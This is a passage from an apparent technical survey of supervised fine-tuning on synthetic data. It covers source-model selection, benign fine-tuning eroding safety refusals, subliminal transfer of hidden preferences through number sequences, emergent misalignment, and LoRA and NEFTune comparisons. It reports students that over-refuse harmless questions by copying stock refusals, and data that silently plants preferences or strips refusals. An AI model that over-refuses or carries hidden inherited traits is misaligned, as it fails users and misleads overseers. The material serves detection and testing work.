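Other researchers build the trade-off into the score. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compares each token's surprisal (its negative log-probability) with its rank among the student's options. The student can learn something new from a token that has a probability of 0.1 but ranks second, whereas one ranked 5,000th may be too unfamiliar. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, their own method did better than this score. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) combines fit with the variety of a source's answers. Its score predicted students' math results better than either the source's own accuracy or the student's loss.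 Compared with using the best-performing source, choosing one by this score improved results by 7% on grade-school math and 2% on harder problems.

A stronger source model can still be the right choice. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that a much stronger teacher gave worse results than a weaker one in pretraining, but that the students benefited from the more capable teacher in later training.

Together, these results support using likelihood to choose among correct answers from capable models, but not choosing a source only because the student assigns its answers high likelihood.

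### A cheap procedure for choosing a source

A developer can compare sources with a few hundred instructions and some short training runs:

1. Choose three to five candidates. Include the strongest model available, a mid-sized one and, if possible, a relative of the student.
2. Have each candidate answer the same 300 to 500 instructions, using the prompts, temperature and length limit planned for the full dataset. The instructions should resemble the requests the student will receive.
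3. Check the answers for accuracy, with software where possible and otherwise by reading a sample or using a reward model. Drop any source that is clearly worse. In Xu and colleagues' results, the average reward was the best predictor apart from CAR, which needs it too.
4. Compute the untuned student's average log-probability per token, using the chat template planned for training. Compare sources only on instructions that all of them answered correctly, and report the lengths alongside. Treat a much lower value as a warning, not as proof that the source is bad.
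5. Train the student on about 1,000 answers from each of the two or three best candidates, with the same instructions and settings. Test it on held-out requests, including some outside the target task, and record the length of its answers. If the student is already instruction-tuned, include its untrained version in the comparison.
6. Repeat the runs with a different sample of instructions if the scores are close.

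Step 4 takes little time. Hu and colleagues scored 30 answers to each of 1,000 questions in about 65 seconds with a 3B student. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) proposes a test for reasoning data that needs even less compute, in which each source only rephrases a sample of questions. The sources whose rephrasings had the lowest loss under the student were the best to train on, so a developer can compare sources without generating long reasoning traces.

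The short runs in step 5 are worth the extra effort because they directly measure how much the student improves. In the CL-bench study, training on 1,000 examples raised the student's score from 13.7% to 20.2%, about 70% of the gain from the full set of 9,625. The study tested only one source this way, so it doesn't show whether small runs would rank several sources correctly.

If reinforcement learning will follow, the comparison should also include a short reinforcement learning run. On CL-bench, the students trained on answers from GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 were three points apart after SFT, but they scored 24.5% and 24.6% after reinforcement learning. On a related test about everyday situations, they remained well apart, at 9.1% and 13.8%.

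## Checking for lost refusals and inherited traits

The CL-bench data taught students to answer questions about long documents, but also changed how well they followed precise instructions. Side effects like this come in two kinds. A student can lose behaviour its developers trained into it earlier, such as refusing to help with fraud, or it can pick up traits of the source model, such as its name or preferences. The first kind affects only students that have already had safety training, because a base model has no trained refusals to lose.

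### Refusals lost to harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models for one pass on Alpaca or Dolly, two ordinary instruction datasets. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share that received a 5.

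| Student | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The same model's starting rates differ because each test used the system prompt (standing instructions) that went with the dataset. After training on Alpaca, the Llama model went from 1 such answer out of 330 to 53 out of 330. People wrote Dolly's answers, so the loss of refusals there can't be a trait inherited from a source model.

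The loss of refusals depended on training settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the Llama model more harmful. More passes over the data didn't necessarily do so, and Qi and colleagues suggest that an overfitted model also becomes worse at answering harmful requests. A low harmfulness rate after long training may therefore mean that the model is less capable rather than safer. The loss also varied by category, with fraud and political campaigning among the worst affected, so an average across categories can hide a serious failure in one of them.

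Mixing in safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, helped only partly. Adding 250 of them to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate after training from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000, the rate was 22.1%, still four times the rate before training.

Results on newer models vary. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, trained Qwen3-14B for three passes on Alpaca examples unrelated to safety. The share of unsafe answers to attack-style prompts rose from 40.8% to 44.9%. Training on secure code raised it to 47.9%, slightly more than training on insecure code (45.4%). Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, also found a fairly modest loss of safety from ordinary benign data. They argue that the risk depends on how far training shifts the student's general tendency to refuse, as well as on whether the content is harmful.

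#### Explanations and risk scores

Qi and colleagues suggest that the student may forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful makes it less cautious. Another explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, such as "I can't", so changing their probability could be enough to remove the refusal.

A third explanation is that a model may keep its refusals through small weight changes in any direction, then lose them quickly once the changes pass some limit. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and measured how far the weights moved in the direction that harmful training would take them. As this distance rose from 0 to 6, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. A model that passes a safety test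 halfway through training can therefore fail it at the end.

The direction may not be specific to harm. The researchers found it by supervised fine-tuning but found the safe direction by DPO, so any supervised fine-tuning could cause some of the movement along it. Deliberately moving the weights along it did make the models less safe, though.

The same measurements give each training example a risk score, which compares the change the example would make to the weights with the harmful and safe directions. The researchers ranked Dolly and Alpaca by this score, took 1,000 examples from each of five risk levels, and trained a separate model on each set. In 10 of 12 tests, the share of harmful requests that the models answered fell at every step from the riskiest set to the safest. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the share was 10.2% with the middle set and 2.6% with the safest. A reward model that rated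 the safety of each answer got the order right in only one of six tests.

Scores from an 8B Qwen model also ranked the sets correctly for the 14B and 32B versions, so a developer could screen data with a small model before training a large one. Without a correction for the size of each update, the score favoured short answers and no longer ranked the sets reliably.

### Borrowed names and stock refusals

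Completions from ChatGPT can contain statements that were true of ChatGPT but are false of the student. Typical examples are "I am ChatGPT, a model trained by OpenAI", "my knowledge ends in September 2021" and "I can't browse the internet". If 40 users in a ShareGPT collection asked "Who made you?" and every answer names OpenAI, all 40 examples teach the student the wrong answer.

Stock refusals spread in the same way, and a low overall share can hide a high rate on one topic. Suppose 500 of 50,000 completions are refusals, or 1%. If 150 of those refusals are responses to the dataset's 200 questions about medicine doses, the refusal rate for those questions is 75%. A student model that treats those questions alike would refuse all of them under greedy decoding, including harmless ones such as how to read a label.

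A developer can easily search the completions for "OpenAI", "ChatGPT", "as an AI language model" and "I cannot". Someone should then read the matches, because a match may be an answer about the history of OpenAI rather than a false claim about the model's identity. The developer can replace wrong names and dates, and remove refusals based on limits that the student doesn't have. Deleting every refusal would be a mistake, particularly with a base model, which would then be trained on no examples of when to decline.

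A student model may call itself ChatGPT even if it never trained on ChatGPT's answers. Web pages quote many conversations with ChatGPT, so the base model may have picked up the name in pretraining. Asking the base model who it is helps to tell whether the habit came from pretraining or from the synthetic completions.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A search can find a name, but some traits leave no visible sign in the completions. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their experiment was repeated on open models by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, as follows:

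1. A system prompt tells the source model that it loves pandas, for example. The model then continues 30,000 sequences of random numbers.
2. Software discards badly formatted answers and anything that isn't a number, and keeps 10,000 of the rest.
3. A student that starts as a copy of the same model trains on these numbers, without the panda prompt. A control student trains on numbers that the model wrote without any such prompt.
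4. Both students name their favourite animal.

The students often adopted the preference, and the effect was larger for politicians than for animals. The control version of Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favourite in about 0.06% of answers, while the version trained on numbers from a source prompted to like Trump did so in about 78%. In a test on the panda data, a simple classifier could hardly distinguish the biased numbers from the control numbers. Qwen also refused fewer questions about politicians after the biased training, so a student can lose refusals and inherit a preference from the same data.

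The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Some preferences moved the wrong way. Qwen named dogs and elephants less often after training on numbers from models that preferred those animals. Chess moves carried preferences less well than numbers did.

#### Why a shared base matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small training step on the source model's outputs moves the student's weights toward the source's, whatever the outputs are about, if the two started from the same weights. A simplified version shows why. Let $d$ be the small difference between the source's weights and the student's, and let $J$ describe how the outputs on the training prompts change with the weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about $Jd$. A gradient step that reduces half the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J d$, where $\eta$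 is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and the direction of the source is

$$
d \cdot (\eta J^\top J d) = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0
$$

The subject of the prompts can change the size of this quantity but not its sign. If the source and student have different bases, $d$ isn't small and the approximation fails. The theorem also covers only one step and doesn't predict how much of a trait will show in the student's answers. In the panda experiment, the preference came from a prompt and not from a change in the source's weights, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

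The Alpaca and ShareGPT answers came from OpenAI models, which don't share a base with a Llama student, so this route is unlikely to matter for them. It matters more when the source is a model related to the student, which is one of the candidates recommended in the previous section.

#### How fragile is it?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on the rank of the LoRA update, meaning how many independent directions it can use. The effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of answers. One student was trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. It named the wolf in 97.9% of answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's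 default prompt.

Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable way for traits to spread, but a negative test is also less reassuring. A developer who tested that student with the default prompt would conclude that it had no fondness for wolves. Many developers use LoRA, so the effect can still occur in practice even if it is a LoRA artifact. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether Cloud and colleagues' strong results on GPT-4.1 also depended on LoRA.

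Rewording the data doesn't reliably stop a model from inheriting traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that preferences for animals could pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, with strong transfer for two of five animals. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the biased data often failed to stop the transfer, while a modified training method reduced it.

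Most defences require knowing which trait to look for. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for unknown traits by training copies of one base model on several datasets from the same source and comparing the weight updates. A trait should appear in every update to about the same extent, while skills vary with the task. Suppose three updates contain a trait in amounts 1.05, 0.90 and 1.05, and a skill in amounts 1, 5 and 9. The skill has the larger average, 5 against 1. Dividing each average by the variance of the amounts reverses the order, giving about 0.5 for the skill and 200 for the trait.

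The developer then exaggerates that direction in the weights and reads the model's outputs. In tests on animal preferences, the animal then appeared in answers to unrelated questions. The method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result.

### Screening data with persona vectors

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to examine the dataset before training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery or malice. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to extract one. The model answers the same questions under two prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it. A judge removes answers that don't show the intended behaviour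 or don't make sense. The vector $v$ is the average activation over the first group of answers minus the average over the second.

To screen an example with instruction $x$ and completion $y$, the student first writes its own answer $y'$. The projection difference is then

$$
\Delta(x, y) = v \cdot \left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right]
$$

where $a$ is the activation at the layer that $v$ came from. Suppose $v$ stands for flattery and the completion scores 2.5 along it. If the student's own answer scores 2.3, training on the completion will change little. If its own answer scores 0.4, the difference is 2.1 and the example pushes the student toward flattery. Averaging over the dataset gives a warning about the whole, and sorting by the difference finds the examples to read first.

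*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested such scores on four datasets in which half the examples contained errors, such as bad medical advice or wrong maths. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the unwanted trait. Computing the projection difference for 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions, a standard gradient-based method. Leaving out the student's own answer cut the 142 seconds to 57. On real chat data from Open Assistant, the simple projection methods filtered unsafe content about as well as the slower methods.

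#### What screening misses

As well as teaching false facts, false completions can make a model's replies to unrelated questions misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people's interests. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on maths answers with different degrees of error and then asked it unrelated questions. After training on mildly wrong answers, 4% of its replies were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the most absurd ones. Persona vectors for dishonesty and overconfidence rose with the degree of error, so screening would have given some warning.

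The persona vectors failed on a finer comparison between two ways of teaching the model the same false news facts. For 11 of 12 facts, having the model assert the fact produced more misalignment than describing a world in which it was true, apparently because the model learned to state the falsehood without replacing the true facts it had learned. The vectors detected falsehood in both datasets but gave them similar scores. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, though it caught most examples in openly harmful ones.

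Screening by topic has a similar weakness. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that human-written documents about villains and domination did not make models misaligned, while model-written instruction data based on the same content did.

*From Data to Behavior* tries to predict the outcome directly. It averages the student's activations over the dataset, adds that average to the untrained student's activations as it answers test questions, and records what changes. The researchers tried this on data carrying hidden preferences that keyword searches and GPT-4o had not found. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

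| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The prediction was close for two preferences, far too low for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. The researchers also tried adding the activations at a range of strengths and chose the best result, which a developer can't do before knowing the outcome.

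The New York result also shows why a test needs a control. The student's preference for New York fell to 0.8% after training on neutral data but only to 3.4% after training on the biased data, so the biased data raised it slightly compared with the control. A before-and-after test without the control would have suggested that the biased data lowered the preference.

### Tests to run before and after training

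Screening can show which examples to read, but it can't replace testing the trained student. The following tests are worth running even when the fine-tuning is unrelated to safety, such as training a model to summarise invoices. Each test compares the trained student with the student before training and, where possible, with a control model trained with the same settings on neutral data.

1. Give the models a fixed set of harmful requests and report the results by category. The set has to be large enough to detect rare failures. If none of 330 requests gets a harmful answer, the true rate could still be about 0.9%, since a model with that rate would pass about one time in 20.
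2. Include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. A student that refuses these has probably copied stock refusals.
3. Ask the student for its name, its maker, its knowledge cutoff and the tools it can use, in several wordings.
4. Ask open questions about preferences, people and values, and sample many answers to each. Read some of them instead of only searching for expected words. Nief and colleagues' wolf students often chose the wolverine, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits pass on together.
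5. Check whether the student still gives true answers to questions it got right before, and whether it keeps to them when a user disagrees. Add a few tests of earlier skills outside the target task.
6. Repeat the tests with the system prompt and template from training and with those planned for users, because a trait may appear under only one of them.
7. Run at least the first test on checkpoints saved during training. If refusals collapse late, an earlier checkpoint may have learned the task and kept them.

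## Comparing variants of supervised fine-tuning on the same data

Comparing a trained student with a control model is also the way to test a new training method. Many variants of supervised fine-tuning change how closely the student copies the completions in its training data. Some add noise during training, some count more tokens in the loss, and others limit how the weights can change. Copying less closely should help most when the completions are poor, so a method can look excellent on one dataset and make no difference on another.

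### The crossed experiment

To separate the effect of a method from the effect of the data, a researcher can train one base model with two methods on each of two datasets, and score all four students on the same test. Let $S(A,1)$ be the score of method A on dataset 1, and so on. The interaction is the gain from method B on dataset 2 minus its gain on dataset 1:

$$
I = \left[S(B,2) - S(A,2)\right] - \left[S(B,1) - S(A,1)\right]
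$$

If $I$ is zero, B adds the same amount on both datasets. Otherwise the gain from B depends on the dataset, so a single figure for "the improvement from B" is misleading.

The results in this table are invented. Method A is ordinary fine-tuning and B is a proposed change to it.

| Invented win rates and answer lengths | Dataset 1 (short completions) | Dataset 2 (long completions) |
|---|---|---|
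| Method A | 30%, 60 tokens | 60%, 220 tokens |
| Method B | 50%, 180 tokens | 64%, 230 tokens |
| Gain from B | 20 points | 4 points |

The interaction is $4 - 20 = -16$ points, so the average gain of 12 points doesn't match the gain on either dataset. Answer length may explain the difference, since B tripled it on dataset 1 and barely changed it on dataset 2. A researcher who trained A on dataset 1 and B on dataset 2 would report a gain of 34 points, but 30 of them would come from the change of dataset.

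Each combination of method and dataset also needs its own learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine models on four datasets from customers of their company, Baseten. The best rate for full fine-tuning changed by a factor of about two between the datasets with the shortest and longest completions, while the best rate for LoRA changed by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4. If a researcher tuned both methods on one dataset and reused the rates on the other, the mismatch would hurt full fine-tuning more, and the result would look like an interaction between method and dataset.

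A shared learning rate can also produce a false ranking of methods on a single dataset. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compares LoRA with many of its proposed improvements. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on commonsense questions with a suitable rate for each method, all the methods peaked at about the same score. The best rate for one variant, LoRA-GA, was more than ten times lower than plain LoRA's, so testing both at LoRA's best rate would have made LoRA-GA look much worse than it is.

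Runs with identical settings still differ because the random seed affects things like the order of the examples. If scores vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each combination has $n$ runs, the standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ for one gain and $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for the interaction. With $\sigma = 2$ points and three runs, these are about 1.6 and 2.3 points. An interaction of −16 points would then be convincing, but one of −4 would not.

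The experiment can fit in 24 runs. A researcher could try three learning rates once in each of the four combinations (12 runs), choose the best rate for each combination on held-out examples, and repeat it with three new seeds (another 12). The new seeds matter because the best of several runs is partly lucky. If method B has an extra setting to tune, method A should get as many tuning runs as B.

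### NEFTune: adding noise to the embeddings

*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise to the student's inputs during fine-tuning. A language model converts each token to an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers. For an example with $L$ tokens, NEFTune draws a random value between −1 and 1 for each of the $Ld$ numbers, multiplies it by $\alpha/\sqrt{Ld}$ and adds the result to the embedding. The total size of the noise is about $\alpha/\sqrt{3}$ however long the example is, so each token in a short example gets more noise than each token in a long one. The completion the student has to predict doesn't change.

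The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on four datasets with and without noise. For the win rates below, GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those of text-davinci-003. OpenPlatypus is a set of science and logic questions, about 90% of them written by people.

| Training data | Ordinary win rate | NEFTune win rate | Gain (points) | Ordinary answer length (characters) | NEFTune answer length (characters) |
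|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8% | 64.7% | 34.9 | 375 | 1,062 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3% | 79.6% | 9.3 | 864 | 1,404 |
| ShareGPT | 68.7% | 76.3% | 7.5 | 1,011 | 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0% | 70.6% | 8.6 | 1,101 | 1,694 |

Much of the average gain of 15 points comes from Alpaca. With Alpaca as dataset 1 and Evol-Instruct as dataset 2, the interaction is about −26 points. Part of that could be a ceiling effect, because a model that already wins 70% of comparisons has less room to improve. Log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, have no ceiling, so they can be used to check this. In log-odds, the gain is 1.46 for Alpaca and 0.50 for Evol-Instruct, so Alpaca still benefits about three times as much.

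The size of the interaction also depends on the judge and the training set-up. With ChatGPT as the judge, the gains were 14.3 points on Alpaca and 5.0 on Evol-Instruct. When the researchers trained the 7B model for one pass with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the base model's weights in 4 bits, the gains were 4.7 and 4.5, and the interaction almost disappeared.

Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to less overfitting. The NEFTune model had a higher loss on Alpaca's completions and a slightly lower loss on Evol-Instruct's, and its answers to the training instructions shared less wording with the training answers. This would explain why NEFTune helps most with Alpaca, whose completions average only 270 characters. The NEFTune model's answers were about four times as long.

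#### How much of the gain is length?

Jain and colleagues argue that length alone can't explain NEFTune's gain. They tested this with LLaMA 1 trained on Alpaca, where ordinary training gave a win rate of 32.4% and NEFTune gave 62.0%. Asking the ordinary model for "a long and comprehensive response" raised its win rate to 48.0%, about half of NEFTune's gain, with no change in training. Those answers averaged 621 characters, compared with NEFTune's 1,058. Preventing the ordinary model from stopping before 250 tokens made its answers as long as NEFTune's, but its win rate rose only to 38.6%. A model that can't stop mostly adds filler, as in the similar test of the longest Alpaca answers, so neither test compares good answers of equal length.

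A small human study also favoured NEFTune. The judges were the paper's own authors, who saw the answers in random order. They preferred NEFTune's answers in 88 of 140 comparisons and called 22 ties, a win rate of 74.6% with ties left out. When GPT-4 compared answers from the same two models, NEFTune's win rate was 92.8%. GPT-4's bias toward long answers could explain some of the difference.

*Long Is More for Alignment* provides a better test of the role of length because its model trained without NEFTune already wrote long answers. The training set was the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers, rewritten by GPT-3.5 Turbo. With Llama 2 7B, NEFTune raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 6.00% to 7.88%, while the average answer grew only from 1,732 to 1,801 characters. The gain in log-odds was 0.29, about a fifth of the gain on the original Alpaca data. Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B gained 0.32 and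 0.20 percentage points, or about two or three of the test's 805 questions. On MT-Bench, the score rose for two of the three models and fell for the other.

NEFTune therefore seems to have some benefit beyond making responses longer, at least for one base model, but most of its gain on Alpaca depends on Alpaca's completions. Changing the data raised the win rate more than adding noise did, as ordinary training on Evol-Instruct reached 70.3%, compared with 64.7% for NEFTune on Alpaca.

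The original experiments have other weaknesses, but these are too small to explain a 35-point gain. Each result comes from one seed, and the researchers tuned the learning rate only for LLaMA 1 on Alpaca. They also tried three noise levels and reported the best. On the datasets with published scores for all three levels, the best score was above the average by about one point or less.

### Training on the instructions too

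Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the instruction out of the loss. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes it, so the student learns to predict the instruction as well as the completion. The loss excludes only the fixed text of the chat template.

The effect of this change depends on how long the completions are compared with the instructions. If an example has $n_I$ instruction tokens and $n_C$ completion tokens, and the software averages the loss over all of them, the completion's share of the loss falls from 100% to

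$$
\frac{n_C}{n_I + n_C}
$$

In one of the datasets, the average instruction has 217 tokens and the average completion has 8, so the completion's share falls to 4%. The student then fits the completion less closely and is trained much more on predicting ordinary text. In LIMA, whose completions are about ten times as long as its instructions, the share falls only to 91%, and the two methods are nearly the same.

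Shi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on each of seven datasets with three methods: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with loss on the instructions, and NEFTune. The first three datasets are selections from older data and are named after benchmarks. The baseline for the win rates is again text-davinci-003.

| Training data | Examples | Completion's share of tokens | Ordinary | Loss on instructions too | NEFTune |
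|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU selection | 13,533 | 4% | 4.4% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| TyDi QA selection | 13,533 | 15% | 5.1% | 10.1% | 8.4% |
| BBH selection | 13,533 | 23% | 36.2% | 44.2% | 39.8% |
| Dolly, small selection | 2,996 | 61% | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% |
| Alpaca selection | 5,305 | 64% | 16.3% | 19.5% | 21.4% |
| Dolly, large selection | 9,229 | 77% | 21.5% | 30.8% | 31.6% |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 91% | 33.1% | 32.9% | 30.5% |

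The win rate roughly doubled on the two datasets with the smallest completion shares and didn't change on LIMA, as expected from the calculation. But the large Dolly selection gained nine points even though completions make up 77% of its tokens, so the gain doesn't depend only on the completion share. The best method also depends on the data. Loss on instructions beat NEFTune on five datasets, but a test on only the Alpaca selection and the large Dolly selection would have favored NEFTune.

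The gain also depends on the number of examples. Shi and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 to 35,000 examples from a larger mixture, keeping the instructions about ten times as long as the completions, and the gain shrank as the samples grew. They argue that a student can quickly memorise a small set of short completions, and that the extra loss slows this down. With more data there is less memorising to prevent. LIMA, the smallest set in the table, didn't benefit, so a small dataset isn't enough without short completions.

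According to Shi and colleagues, Huerta-Enochian and Ko had already found that the weight given to the instruction matters for data with short completions but not for data with long ones. This supports the main pattern, but the evidence that overfitting causes it is mixed. On LIMA, training with the instruction loss reduced the student's loss on a different dataset from 1.32 to 1.17 but did not improve its win rate.

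Longer answers probably don't explain these gains. In the samples of different sizes, the two methods produced answers of similar length, and the model trained with the instruction loss still won more often. It also averaged 0.5 to 2.5 points higher across 18 benchmarks that don't use a judge, on all seven datasets. Mostly, though, the instruction loss just reduced how much fine-tuning lowered these scores. The untuned model averaged 49.3, and only the model trained on LIMA with the instruction loss scored higher, at 49.6.

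The learning rate is a possible confound because every run used $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Giving the completions less weight may have much the same effect as lowering the learning rate, so a lower rate might have given ordinary fine-tuning some of the same benefit. Training for fewer passes probably wouldn't have let ordinary fine-tuning match the new method, at least on the large Dolly selection, where the new method stayed ahead at every number of passes tested.

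### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$
W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA
$$

Here $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, unrelated to the noise level in NEFTune. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many. Training so few entries could limit how much a student copies from its data.

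Ghosh and colleagues measured how far each method moves a model from its base. As Lin and colleagues did in their token comparison, they gave the base model the tuned model's answer up to each point and compared the two models' predictions for the next token. They used three measures: the KL divergence between the models' probabilities, the probability the base model gave to the tuned model's choice, and the rank of that choice among the base model's options.

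LoRA shifted the models' predictions much less than full fine-tuning did on all three measures, and training on more data hardly increased the shift. Most of LoRA's shift was in the first 5% of each sentence, while full fine-tuning changed the predictions throughout. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that LoRA mainly teaches a model how to begin its sentences, and that the rest comes from what the model learned in pretraining.

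The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, of the factuality of answers from Llama 2 7B trained on a mixture of open instruction datasets.

| Method | 1,000 examples | 326,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.13 | 3.35 |
| LoRA | 3.48 | 3.72 |

LoRA with 1,000 examples beat full fine-tuning with 326 times as many on the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. But the size of LoRA's advantage depends heavily on the amount of data. At 7B, it falls from 1.35 to 0.37 as the data grow. More data also raised the helpfulness of the 7B model trained with LoRA from 3.46 to 3.85, although the paper describes adding data as ineffective for LoRA.

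#### The shared learning rate

Ghosh and colleagues used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The same rate affects the two methods differently because LoRA applies it to $A$ and $B$, and the model changes only through their product. In O'Neill and colleagues' tests, the best rate was about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning and $10^{-3}$ for LoRA. If Ghosh and colleagues' models behaved similarly, their LoRA runs used about a twentieth of the best rate.

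A low learning rate alone would keep a model close to its base, so the small token shift may come from the low rate as much as from LoRA. The effect of a higher rate on factuality is harder to predict, because the LoRA student might learn more from the data or might copy more of the data's mistakes.

The learning rate may also have been too high for some of the fully tuned models. Mistral 7B scored 1.20 for factuality after full fine-tuning on Alpaca and 4.29 after LoRA. A score so close to the minimum suggests training broke the model. *Long Is More for Alignment* reports a reasonable MT-Bench score of 5.35 out of 10 for Mistral 7B trained on the same 52,000 examples, so the data isn't an obvious cause.

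Ghosh and colleagues also tested NEFTune on Alpaca and rated its factuality at 2.47, against 3.42 for LoRA. The same doubt applies, because NEFTune used full fine-tuning.

#### Results with tuned learning rates

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, tuning the learning rate separately for each condition. It trains Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on the Tülu 3 data and part of OpenThoughts 3, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. When each method used its best rate, the loss fell at the same pace for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning.

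Low-rank LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning after enough training steps, and sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines attributes this to capacity, since small matrices can store only so much about the data. So the amount of data matters, but a typical instruction dataset fits within the capacity of a suitable LoRA. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on about 100,000 instruction pairs and on about 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. Thinking Machines cites it as evidence that LoRA does worse when training resembles pretraining.

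Other settings can also make LoRA look worse than it is. Applying it only to the attention layers, a common choice in earlier work, gave poorer results even with the same number of trainable weights. Large batches increased LoRA's loss more than full fine-tuning's.

O'Neill and colleagues found that full fine-tuning had a small but consistent advantage over LoRA. With 5,000 examples and tuned learning rates, its loss on held-out data was as low as LoRA's or lower in all 72 matched comparisons, though LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's reduction in loss. Among the LoRA runs, the dataset accounted for 69% to 88% of the variation in how much training reduced the loss, while learning rate and batch size accounted for at most 7% each. These figures exclude 38 failed runs at the highest learning rate, so they understate the harm a bad rate can do. The datasets are private, so outsiders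 can't examine their completions.

Neither study settles whether LoRA gives more factual answers than full fine-tuning, because both rely mainly on loss. O'Neill and colleagues found that runs with lower loss tended to produce answers that were judged better, but they compared runs with the same model, data and recipe. Their finding may not apply to comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which are different recipes. A proper test of Ghosh and colleagues' claim would repeat their factuality ratings with the learning rate tuned for each method and each amount of data.

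The learning rate can easily decide such a comparison. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise unsafe prompts, with 15 seeds for each method. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, a difference of 2.1 points (90% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.0). Repeating the runs made the gap statistically clear but couldn't identify its cause. A later search found that the fixed rate had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so the difference in tuning was larger than the gap between the methods. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also describes LoRA as more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning.

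### Predicting interactions for newer methods

Some newer methods give each token its own weight in the loss. Xie and colleagues describe several that base this weight on $p$, the student's probability for the token in the data. In ordinary fine-tuning, the upward push on that token's raw score is $1-p$. Weighting the loss by $p$ changes the push to $p(1-p)$. For a token with $p = 0.01$, the push falls from 0.99 to about 0.01, while for one with $p = 0.9$ it only falls from 0.10 to 0.09. The student therefore learns very little from tokens to which it assigns a very low probability.

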